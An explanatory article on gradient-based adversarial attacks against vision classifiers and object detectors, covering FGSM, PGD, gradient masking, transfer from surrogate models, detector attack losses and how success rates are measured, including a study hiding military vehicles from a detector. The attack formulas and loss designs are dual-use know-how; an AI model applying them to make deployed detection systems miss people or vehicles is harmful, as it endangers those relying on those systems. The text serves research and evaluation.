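# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on recovered vision models

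## How gradients turn a known model into an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For a vision model, the input is an image, and the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. Attackers usually calculate which alterations to make. A vision model is in effect a very long formula that turns pixel values into scores, so anyone who has the formula can work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the scores. The list of these effects is called a gradient, and attacks that use it are gradient-based attacks.

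A model's formula is sometimes easier to obtain than its developer intended. Drones, phones and cars run vision models on board, and researchers have copied some of these models from a device's memory or program files, or rebuilt them from the device's physical emissions. A working copy made this way, without the developer's help, is called a recovered model. Its holder can compute gradients through it in private, as often as they like, and submit only the finished image to the original model. How much the copy adds to the danger depends on what an attacker could have done without it.

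### Weights, loss and the input gradient

A neural network passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored coefficients, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, write the network as nested functions, F(x) = fₙ(θₙ, … f₂(θ₂, f₁(θ₁, x))), where x is the image and each θ stands for the weights of one layer. The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers. A classifier, which sorts images into a fixed set of classes, outputs a probability for each class.

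To set the network's weights, the developer feeds it labelled images and scores each answer with a loss function, J(θ, x, y), where θ is the weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. The loss is often cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13, and a probability of 0.24 gives a loss of about 1.4. Backpropagation then works from the output layer towards the input to calculate how fast the loss would change with each weight. The developer shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many times over the training set. The weights stay fixed when the model goes into a product.

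An attacker uses the same algorithm, backpropagation, but keeps the weights fixed and continues one stage further, to the pixels, to get the input gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). This gradient has one number for each pixel value, which is positive if raising that value increases the loss and negative if lowering it does. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as training on a single image. An object detector, which also draws boxes around the things it finds, has a loss with more terms, but its input gradient is computed the same way.

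### What each level of access allows

Computing an input gradient requires a model's architecture and weights, and white-box access means knowing both. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that the attacker also knows any defence around the model, except for the random numbers that a randomised defence draws when it runs. Someone with an exact recovered model has white-box access to the network itself, but may not know its defences.

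An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how far the probability moves. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that such an estimate can replace the true gradient in an attack, but that this fails when the system returns only its top label. The method is also slow. Its simple version needs at least one query for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, while an attacker who has the weights needs only one backward pass.

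A black-box attacker can avoid estimating the target's gradients by crafting the image on a surrogate model, a different model that stands in for the target. The attack then depends on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also succeeds against another.

Gray-box access lies between white-box and black-box access. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or know which public model the developer fine-tuned (trained further) on their own images. Either fact helps the attacker choose a surrogate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities, but papers define the levels of access differently. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, count an attacker with partial information about the model's inner workings as black-box.

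### The fast gradient sign method

An attacker who could change the whole image freely would not need gradients, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Most digital images store each value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often give the budget in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is common, and some papers write it as 8. The images within the budget form a box around the original, with one dimension for each pixel value.

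A perturbation budget is meaningless if it is too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) observes that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which would defeat any classifier. Limiting how far each value can move is a laboratory convention. Tramèr and colleagues use this limit as a standard benchmark, but say that resisting attacks within it is not the end goal of secure machine learning.

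The simplest way to spend the budget comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let η be the change to the image. For a small η, the loss lies close to its first-order approximation, the flat surface that touches the loss at x:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The attacker cannot alter the first term on the right, so the task is to make the dot product as large as possible while no element of η exceeds ε in size. The dot product is a sum with one term for each pixel value, ηᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at that value. No term affects any other, so the attacker can maximise each by itself. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = +ε; if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way ηᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), and the term contributes ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Applied to the whole image, this is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or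 FGSM:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Afterwards the attacker clips any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The formula uses only the sign of each gradient, not its size, because the budget limits each pixel separately. Changing a pixel with little influence doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the strong effect of such small changes to the number of pixels. They begin with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, plus a constant. A change η adds w·η to the score. If η = ε·sign(w), the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. The shift in the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

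Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and an image gets a score of 2.0 for its correct class. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns a score s of 2.0 into a probability of 0.88. The absolute values of the weights add up to 200. With a budget of ε = 4/255, or 0.0157, the gradient-sign step moves every input by 0.0157 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.0157 × 200 = 3.14. The new score is −1.14, a probability of 0.24, so the classifier no longer picks the correct class, and a budget of 3/255 would also have been enough to change its answer.

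If a coin toss decides the direction for each input instead, every pixel moves exactly as far as before, but the 10,000 contributions of ±0.000314 mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about 0.000314 × √10,000, or 0.03, so the score stays near 2.0. The gradient-sign step is therefore a hundred times as effective as noise of the same size. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the resolution of the image. With 100 inputs and the same weights, the gradient-sign step would move the score by only 0.03.

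Even in this example, the first-order formula underestimates the damage. It predicts that the loss will rise from 0.13 to 0.50, but the loss actually rises to 1.42, because the score is linear in the input and the loss is not. The direction is still right, since a lower score always means a higher loss. For this type of model, logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging change in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

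According to the 2014 argument, deep networks are not linear but come close, because designers prefer parts that make a network easier to train, such as rectified linear units (which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero). The original results fit this view, though they are old and come from models that are small by later standards. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 brought a shallow softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a deeper design of the period, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The team justified such a large ε, a quarter of the full range, by noting that MNIST images are almost black and white, so people can still read the altered digits easily. For GoogLeNet, a network for ordinary photographs, the demonstration picture needed only ε = 0.007, which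 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's own rescaling. As a control, the same team trained maxout networks on images with random noise of ±ε. FGSM still produced an error rate of 86.2%, about what one would expect if random noise has little in common with gradient steps.

A network of rectified linear units consists of many linear pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version do not sit on the same piece, and that the path between them crosses more creases than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the 2014 linear explanation. The finding is a less serious problem for FGSM itself, which only needs the signs of the gradient to stay reasonably accurate across the box of allowed changes. The gradient can shift slightly at many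 creases without most of its signs flipping. How accurate the signs remain has to be measured. Tramèr and colleagues tested a one-step relative of FGSM on a standard Inception v3, a classifier of photographs from the large ImageNet collection. The single step often changed the classifier's answer, but on average it reached only 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached.

### Projected gradient descent

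Projected Gradient Descent, or PGD, takes many short steps where FGSM takes one long one, and computes a fresh gradient after each. (The attack climbs the loss; the name comes from descending its negative.) In the version that Mądry and colleagues use, it runs like this:

1. Start at a random point inside the box around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
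4. Bring any value that has left the box back to the nearest edge, and keep all values within the valid range of an image.
5. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds. A thorough tester then starts again from other random points and keeps the most damaging result.

Each round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection back into the box in step 4. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the team allowed ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and took seven steps of size 2. Seven steps could move a pixel by up to 14, so the attack has room to change direction, and the projection keeps each pixel within 8 of its original value.

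On the linear classifier of the worked example, PGD's extra steps would gain nothing over FGSM. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so PGD would end in the same corner of the box that FGSM reaches in one step. In a deep network, the gradient's signs change along the way, and PGD can adjust its direction at each step.

Experiments by Mądry and colleagues support treating PGD as the test to pass. They started it from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR10 images, and the runs ended far apart but with nearly equal losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they grant that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. They also trained a CIFAR10 model to resist PGD. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after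 twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points compared with twenty-step PGD.

### When the gradient misleads

When FGSM succeeds, the tester has an image within the budget that the model gets wrong. A failure is only weak evidence that no such image exists, because FGSM tries a single corner of the box, and a box in 10,000 dimensions has 2^10,000 corners. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that used only FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. At that budget an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so the reported accuracy can only reflect a weak attack.

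Tramèr and colleagues took apart a less obvious case. They had an Inception v3 network from earlier work whose training included adversarial examples from Step-LL, the one-step relative of FGSM mentioned above, which moves the image towards the class that the model rates least likely. They attacked it and an ordinary Inception v3 with a budget of 16/256, on 10,000 test images, and obtained these error rates:

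| Attack | Ordinary model | Model trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step computed on another model (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step of half the budget, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

A model trained on one-step adversarial examples remained vulnerable, even though the one-step attack raised its error rate only from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6%. Adding a random step before the gradient step brought back most of the weakness. Training had given the loss surface sharp local curves around each image, so the gradient there did not point in a useful direction for the attack. The average gradient was larger than in the ordinary model, so the surface had not become flat. A random step followed by a gradient step also worked better than two gradient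 steps, which means the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction. The training procedure rewards a low loss on one-step examples, and a network can achieve that either by withstanding strong examples or by causing the gradient step to produce weak ones. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes models that do the latter as only seemingly robust.

In gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to an attacker, but the model is still easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues studied defences that mask gradients by design and found a way round each cause they identified. Some defences contain an operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker can run that operation normally on the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the operation only cleans up the image and returns nearly what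 it received, the attacker can simply skip it on the backward pass. Other defences randomise the input or the network, so each gradient reflects only one random draw, and the attacker can recover a useful direction by averaging over many draws. Others run the image through a long loop of repeated computation, which makes the gradient vanish or explode on the backward pass. A change of variables can fix this. The team tried these remedies on nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose developers had claimed white-box security. Seven relied on masking. Of those, six failed completely and one failed partly, within the perturbation limits their developers had chosen, and four dropped to 0% accuracy.

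The same paper lists signs that a model may be masking its gradients. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, or black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited one does not bring it to 100%. None of these should happen if the gradient attack works properly. Many researchers went on to treat the list as a complete test, although Athalye and colleagues had said it might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some masked models show none of the signs.

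### Transfer from surrogate models

Masking hides the target's gradients, but an attacker can use gradients from another model. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that this works because a perturbation only has to point in roughly the same direction as the target's gradient and be large enough. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the others. They tested this by giving adversarial examples made on a maxout network to a much simpler softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake.

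In 2016, Papernot and colleagues built an attack that needs only the target's labels. They collected a few images, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then used the surrogate's gradients to create new images in regions where its output was changing, had the target label those too, and continued training. Finally, they used FGSM on the surrogate to generate adversarial examples for the target. A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples. After only 800 queries each, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the idea to pairs of different model types, including decision trees.

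Those percentages need some care because the researchers had created the hosted models under their own accounts, and the Amazon and Google models classified handwritten digits, which the attack altered by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the full range. The Inception figures in the table above are more modest. On photographs, with a budget of 16/256, a step computed on Inception v4 raised the ordinary Inception v3's error rate from 22.0% to 43.8%, compared with 69.6% for a step computed on v3 itself. Knowing the architecture seems to help somewhat. In tests on a local digit model, Papernot and colleagues got the best transfer from a surrogate with the target's own architecture, though surrogates of other designs still levelled off at transfer rates between 72% and 80%.

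When a model's gradients are masked, an attack computed on a surrogate can succeed more often than one computed on the model itself. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit model on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded 10.12% of the time with the model's own gradients and 38.54% of the time with a surrogate's. When they trained with the full 0.3, both rates fell to around 1%. An attacker who has the weights but uses a naive method can therefore do worse than an outsider. The outsider has no overall advantage, though, because the holder of the weights can also train a surrogate, take a random step first, or switch to PGD.

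Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative attacks cause more errors than single-step attacks on the model they were made on but transfer less often to other models, perhaps because many steps fit the perturbation to the quirks of one network. The CIFAR10 results of Mądry and colleagues do not fit this pattern neatly. PGD did slightly more damage than FGSM when both were transferred from a second copy of their hardened model.

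The same experiments roughly measure how much access to the weights helps an attacker. The target, the budget and the attack (seven steps of PGD) stay the same, and only the source of the gradients changes. With the target's own weights, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0%. With a copy of the same architecture, hardened in the same way from a different random start, it fell to 64.2%. With the same architecture after ordinary training, it fell only to 86.0%, so knowing the architecture alone was almost no help against this model. These results cover one benchmark of small images and one hardened network, and the ordinary Inception v3 was much more vulnerable to gradients from other models.

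## Measuring attacks on object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, so it is easy to count how often an attack makes it wrong. An object detector returns a list of labeled boxes, and an attack can remove boxes, add new ones, shift them or change their labels. Researchers count these effects in different ways, so two papers that both report a success rate of 80% may describe attacks of very different strength.

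### What a detector outputs

YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that appears in many attack papers, follows the usual steps. It lays three grids over the image, with 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells, and predicts three boxes for every cell (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Daedalus*). This makes 10,647 boxes per image, even if the scene is empty. Each box has a position, a width and a height, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for each class, such as person or car. A box's confidence is its objectness score multiplied by its highest class score.

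Almost all of these boxes are useless, and the software removes them in two stages. It first drops every box scoring below a threshold, commonly 0.5. Several boxes usually remain around each object, so the software then runs non-maximum suppression (NMS). For each class, NMS keeps the most confident box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with whatever is left. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If one of two identical squares moves sideways by a third of its width, their IoU drops to 0.5.

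Detection transformers, a newer family, predict a short list of boxes directly, without the dense grid of objectness scores or NMS. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) note in *Corrupting Attention* that attacks built for the older designs are much less effective against detection transformers.

### From boxes to mAP

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew around the real objects. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a real object reaches a set value, usually 0.5. Each real object can match only one detection, so duplicates count as errors. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

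Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. The tester ranks the detections of one class by confidence and computes precision and recall at each step down the list. AP is the area under the resulting curve, using at each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. The label mAP50 means that a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5. The main score for COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, is stricter because it averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

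Suppose a test set contains four cars, and a detector returns five boxes labelled "car". In order of confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The detector reaches a recall of 0.5 with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75 with a precision of 0.75, and never finds the fourth car. Its AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. An attack that hides two of the three detected cars, leaving only the most confident correct box, lowers the AP to 0.25. An attack that instead adds ten false boxes at the top of the ranking lowers it to 0.16, although the detector still finds the same three cars.

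A fall in mAP doesn't show which kind of error caused it. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which deals with radar images, lists missed targets, false alarms and shifted boxes as possible causes. It also reports that, under its attack, a YOLOv5 detector missed 41.3% of the targets and produced about one false alarm per image.

mAP can also miss damage altogether, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If an attack cut every confidence to a tenth of its value, the ranking would stay the same, and so would mAP, as long as the tester kept the low-scoring boxes. A product with a threshold of 0.5 would return nothing.

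### How the goal changes the attacker's loss

An attacker usually raises a classifier's loss for the correct label, but has more options against a detector. *TOG* (2020), short for targeted objectness gradient, replaces the correct output with y', the output the attacker wants, and uses PGD-like steps to lower the loss. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) describes this as editing the ground truth, the list of correct boxes that a detector normally learns from. The attacker can edit the detector's own predictions instead, so the method doesn't require labelled images.

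- To make objects vanish, the attacker sets y' to an empty list. According to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), the objectness part of the loss is enough for this, because it dominates the decision on whether an object exists. The attack lowers recall.
- To invent objects, the attacker uses the objectness part again but pushes the scores up. In the example that *TOG* shows, the detector returns a large number of imprecise boxes, all with high confidence.
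- To mislabel objects, the attacker keeps the boxes and replaces the classes. The output looks normal apart from the labels, so this attack is harder to notice.
- An attacker with no particular result in mind raises the loss on the true boxes, as in the classifier attacks.

Wang and colleagues had a different goal, which was to flood the output with boxes by getting them past NMS. NMS deletes a box only if it overlaps a more confident one, so their attack, Daedalus, makes the boxes confident and very small. For each box with confidence c, width w and height h, in an image of width W and height H, the loss is

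(c − 1)² + (wh / WH)²

averaged over all boxes of the classes under attack. The first term pulls the confidence towards 1, and the second shrinks the box until it no longer touches its neighbours. The team also tried reducing the overlap between every pair of boxes directly. This took about 2,376 seconds per image, compared with 1,337 for the simpler loss, and it failed more often at high attack strengths.

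On YOLOv3, Daedalus pushed the false positive rate, the share of returned boxes that are wrong, as high as 99.9%. It lowered mAP from 45–59% to 0–17.8%, depending on the settings. Neither figure measures how many real objects still had a correct box, because many confident false boxes bring mAP close to zero by themselves. The tests were small, with ten images for most settings and 100 for two. Daedalus weighs the total change to the image against the loss instead of fixing a perturbation budget, so its results are hard to compare with those of attacks at a given ε.

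The same team looked at 1,696 detection projects on GitHub and found that 1,561 used one of seven popular models, often with the same public weights. They made images that worked on three of these models at once and concluded that such an image could already break 54.9% of the projects. They calculated this figure by adding up how often the three models appear and did not attack the projects themselves.

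*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed not to depend on objectness scores or NMS. Its loss uses only the final boxes and class scores. The attack moves the best boxes towards the top left corner of the image, lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score for background. Another loss term concentrates the perturbation on fine texture. Because the attack both moves boxes and relabels objects as background, a fall in mAP doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

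### One attack, four success rates

Attack success rate (ASR) depends on what the researchers count. Suppose a detector finds 300 of the 500 objects in 100 test images, with at least one in every image. After the attack, it finds 60 of those 300 and no others. ASR is 80% if the researchers count lost detections, 55% if they count the images that lost every detection, and 97% if they count the images that lost at least one.

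| What counts as a success | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A found object that the detector now misses | 240 of 300 | 80% |
| Any object that the detector misses | 440 of 500 | 88% |
| An image that loses every detection | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| An image that loses at least one detection | 97 of 100 | 97% |

All four rates describe the same attack. The 88% includes 200 objects that the detector had already missed, so an attack that did nothing would score 40% by this count. The per-image rates also depend on how many objects each image contains. If the detector found three objects in every image and an attack removed each independently with probability one half, 87.5% of images would lose at least one detection and 12.5% would lose all three.

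Published definitions of attack success differ in what they count, as two papers on backdoors show. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that a trigger in the image later causes an error. *BadDet+* (2026) counts objects, with a separate test image for each one. *DETOUR* (2026) counts images and changes the rule with the attacker's goal. A disappearance attack succeeds only if the detector misses every object in the image, or every object of the chosen class, while a mislabelling attack needs just one box with the attacker's label.

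A detector can return both a wrong label and the correct one for the same object, so counting only wrong labels can miss the correct ones. *BadDet+* therefore also reports how often the detector still finds the object under its true label. On one set of images, an older attack had a success rate of 79.8%, yet the detector still returned the true label for 81.2% of the objects. Most of the time, the attack had added a wrong box and left the right one in place. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) reports separate success rates for removing a detection, changing its label and adding a false detection, which avoids part of the confusion.

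### Confidence thresholds and patch area

The same attack can count as a success or a failure depending on the detector's confidence threshold. In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) tested adversarial patches, which are patterns that cover only part of a scene but can have any colours. He printed them on T-shirts, filmed a person wearing each shirt two metres from the camera, and ran YOLOv2 on about 200 frames per shirt with a threshold of 0.40. One patch had a success rate of 0%, although it lowered the detector's average confidence to 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a chequerboard shirt. At a threshold of 0.75, the detector would probably have missed the wearer in many of the same frames.

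Niederhut's main argument concerns size. In his survey of earlier work, reported success had grown along with the area of the patches, and he suspected that area explained more of the improvement than better methods did. His own tests gave these results:

| Pattern | Printed size | Success rate against YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch made for a large print | 35 × 25 cm | 43% |
| The same patch, smaller | 25 × 19 cm | 22% |
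| Patch made for a small print | 35 × 25 cm | 0% |
| The same patch, smaller | 25 × 19 cm | 2% |
| Small repeating pattern | Whole shirt | 89% |

Roughly halving the area of the patch made for a large print also halved its success rate. The whole-shirt pattern did best, but it was trained with a different method, so its success can't be attributed to area alone. Area seems to explain much of the reported success, but the pattern also has to be effective, since the patch made for a small print failed even when printed at 35 × 25 cm.

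Niederhut also printed three attacks from published papers and got a success rate of 0% for each, although two of them had published success rates of 63% and 50% in physical tests. He had copied the patterns from screenshots of the papers, which may have blurred details that mattered. When he shrank the test images of his own pattern to a quarter of their width and height, its success rate fell from 89% to 7%. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the original results, but it shows how much a success rate can depend on printing and image resolution. Three years later, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) still criticized papers for rarely reporting success as a function of patch area.

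### The TNO study of military vehicles

In a digital attack on the whole image, the perturbation budget plays the role of patch area. A study from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured its effect on a detector of military vehicles. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used the vanishing attack from *TOG* to make universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, with no fresh calculation for each frame. (The study calls it a patch, but it covers the full image and is nearly invisible.)

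The footage came from a public database of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, several armoured vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each drove in a circle 100 metres across, 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the cameras. The team fine-tuned separate YOLOv3 models for daytime infrared, night-time infrared and daytime visible-light recordings. They then trained perturbations on frames from part of the footage and measured mAP50 on the rest.

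To choose a budget, they made a separate perturbation for each value from 4/255 to 11/255 and tested it on daytime infrared. Four of the results show how poorly mAP tracks the number of vehicles that the detector finds:

| Budget | mAP50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.59 | 72% | 70% |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 85% | 72% |
| 5/255 | 0.18 | 17% | 14% |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 67% | 37% |
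| 8/255 | 0.03 | 9% | 4% |

At a perturbation of 4/255, mAP fell by a third, but the detector found as many vehicles as before. Perturbations of 5/255 and 6/255 produced nearly the same mAP, but recall was more than twice as high at 6/255. Results varied widely within each row, so small differences mean little. The team chose 8/255 as a compromise between strength and visibility.

For the main test, they made a perturbation from footage of two vehicles, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV, and applied it to the other seven. On daytime infrared the median reduction in mAP was above 95%, the figure in the study's abstract. The other cameras gave lower reductions, with medians that follow from the results for each vehicle:

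| Recording | Mean mAP50 before | Mean mAP50 after | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 89% |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 78% |

The detector had trained on all nine vehicles, including the seven that were not used to create the perturbation. Percentage reductions also don't show how well the detector worked before the attack. The MT-LB, a tracked carrier, has a reduction of 100% on daytime infrared, but the detector's initial mAP for it was only 0.11.

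A perturbation made only from footage at 1,500 metres also worked at the other distances, with reductions of 78% to 100%. The abstract gives a median above 95% here too, but the median of the results for each distance is about 90%. The 100% reduction was at 4,500 metres, where the detector's mAP was 0.10 before the attack.

Two controls support the view that a perturbation's pattern matters more than the amount of noise. Random noise with the same maximum size as the trained perturbation reduced mAP by less than 1%. The trained perturbation reduced mAP by 89% when intact and by 16% when its pixels were shuffled.

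The effect shrank when the team applied a perturbation to another type of recording. Moving it between day and night infrared reduced mAP by about 40%, while the visible-light perturbation reduced it by only 7% on daytime infrared and 2% on nighttime infrared. Each type of recording had its own detector, so this test seems to have changed the weights as well as the images. If so, it roughly indicates how much an attacker can do with gray-box access, but it cannot separate the effect of changing the weights from that of changing the camera.

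Van Lier and colleagues call their attack a worst case, in which the adversary has perfect knowledge of a fully compromised system. They mention insiders, theft and reverse engineering of captured hardware as ways to get the model, but consider success unlikely against well-protected military systems. The attacker must also get the perturbation into the camera's output, for instance during maintenance or through a software update. This step doesn't require the model. They add that trained operators might notice the pattern, and that a detector that suddenly finds nothing could arouse suspicion.

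### Results on current detectors

Newer detectors are still vulnerable, at least to attackers who have the weights. The table gives results for perturbations of the whole image on COCO photographs. It includes an attack from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), which Jayasundara and colleagues used as their main comparison.

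| Attack | Detector | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | mAP50 | 51.0 | 0.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | VFNet | mAP50 | 51.3 | 5.5 |
| Yahn and colleagues | DETR-R50 | mAP, IoU 0.50–0.95 | 42.1 | 4.1 |
| Jayasundara and colleagues | DETR-R50 | mAP, IoU 0.50–0.95 | 42.1 | 0.97 |
| Yahn and colleagues | DINO-Swin-L | mAP, IoU 0.50–0.95 | 56.8 | 7.3 |
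| Jayasundara and colleagues | DINO-Swin-L | mAP, IoU 0.50–0.95 | 56.8 | 1.44 |

DETR and DINO are detection transformers. They use attention, in which each part of the image gathers information from other parts, with weights that the network calculates for every new image. Jayasundara and colleagues took the parts of the image where the detector had found objects and pushed their attention towards a useless pattern, such as equal weight on everything. Their loss did not include the detector's output. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the attack made detection collapse, while random noise with the same budget left DETR-R50 at 39.9.

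An attacker can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy without having its weights. Perturbations made on DINO-R50 lowered the mAP of DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 12.4, compared with 0.97 for perturbations made on DETR-R50 itself. Perturbations made on DETR-R50 lowered the mAP of DINO-R50 from 49.2 to 12.2, compared with 4.2 for those made on DINO-R50 itself. The attacks probably transfer better because the two detectors are closely related. Seven older attacks that used surrogate models left DETR-R50 with an mAP between 6.0 and 28.6. Most of them had twice the budget, and the strongest took more than 3,000 steps.

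Patches also transfer better between similar models. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch made on YOLOv5 had a success rate of 87% against YOLOv2, but patches made on YOLO models reached only 4% to 30% against Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Niederhut found even less transfer. His YOLOv2 pattern never worked on YOLOv3, his YOLOv3 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 53% of frames, and neither worked on Faster R-CNN. He suspects that earlier papers reported better transfer because they measured a drop in average precision, which also counts badly placed boxes and is easier to achieve than hiding a person completely.

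Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, dealt with several of these measurement problems at once. They made a patch for each of eleven models, including recent YOLO versions and small vision-language models (which take written instructions and can return boxes as text), and pasted it digitally onto pictures of people. Any patch hides part of the person, so the team first tried a plain grey one of the same size. They counted an attack as successful only if the model found the person behind the grey patch and lost them behind the adversarial one:

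conditional ASR = people lost behind the adversarial patch / people found behind the grey patch

where the numerator counts only people who also appear in the denominator. On this measure, YOLO11s failed in 78.3% of cases, YOLO26s in 65.3% and RT-DETRv2, a detection transformer, in 61.9%. The vision-language models ranged from 9.2% to 57.7%. The choice of pictures mattered a great deal. The patch for YOLO11s succeeded in 66.7% of cases on one of the three image collections and 100% on another, which had only 41 test images. On street scenes from a car's cameras, which none of the patches had trained on, the rate rose to 86.1% for YOLO11s and fell to 38.7% for YOLO26s.

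Liang and colleagues found that when YOLO11s failed, it usually produced no box. Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, always returned a box, but in 20.1% of cases the box was in the wrong place. Requiring an IoU of 0.9 instead of 0.5 raised Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate to 95.6% on the same outputs. The team regards a misplaced box as more dangerous than a missing one, since the rest of the system may not be able to tell it from a correct detection. Which is more dangerous will depend on the product, because a missing box can also be mistaken for an empty road.

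### What a paper needs to report

A reader can interpret a success rate, including the 82.3% reported for a detector recovered from a drone, only if the paper also gives the following:

- The unit of counting and the number of cases, with a clear statement of whether objects that the detector missed before the attack are among them.
- The detector's recall, precision and mAP on the same images without the attack.
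- The confidence threshold and the IoU threshold, preferably with results at several values of each.
- Separate figures for missing, false, mislabelled and misplaced boxes.
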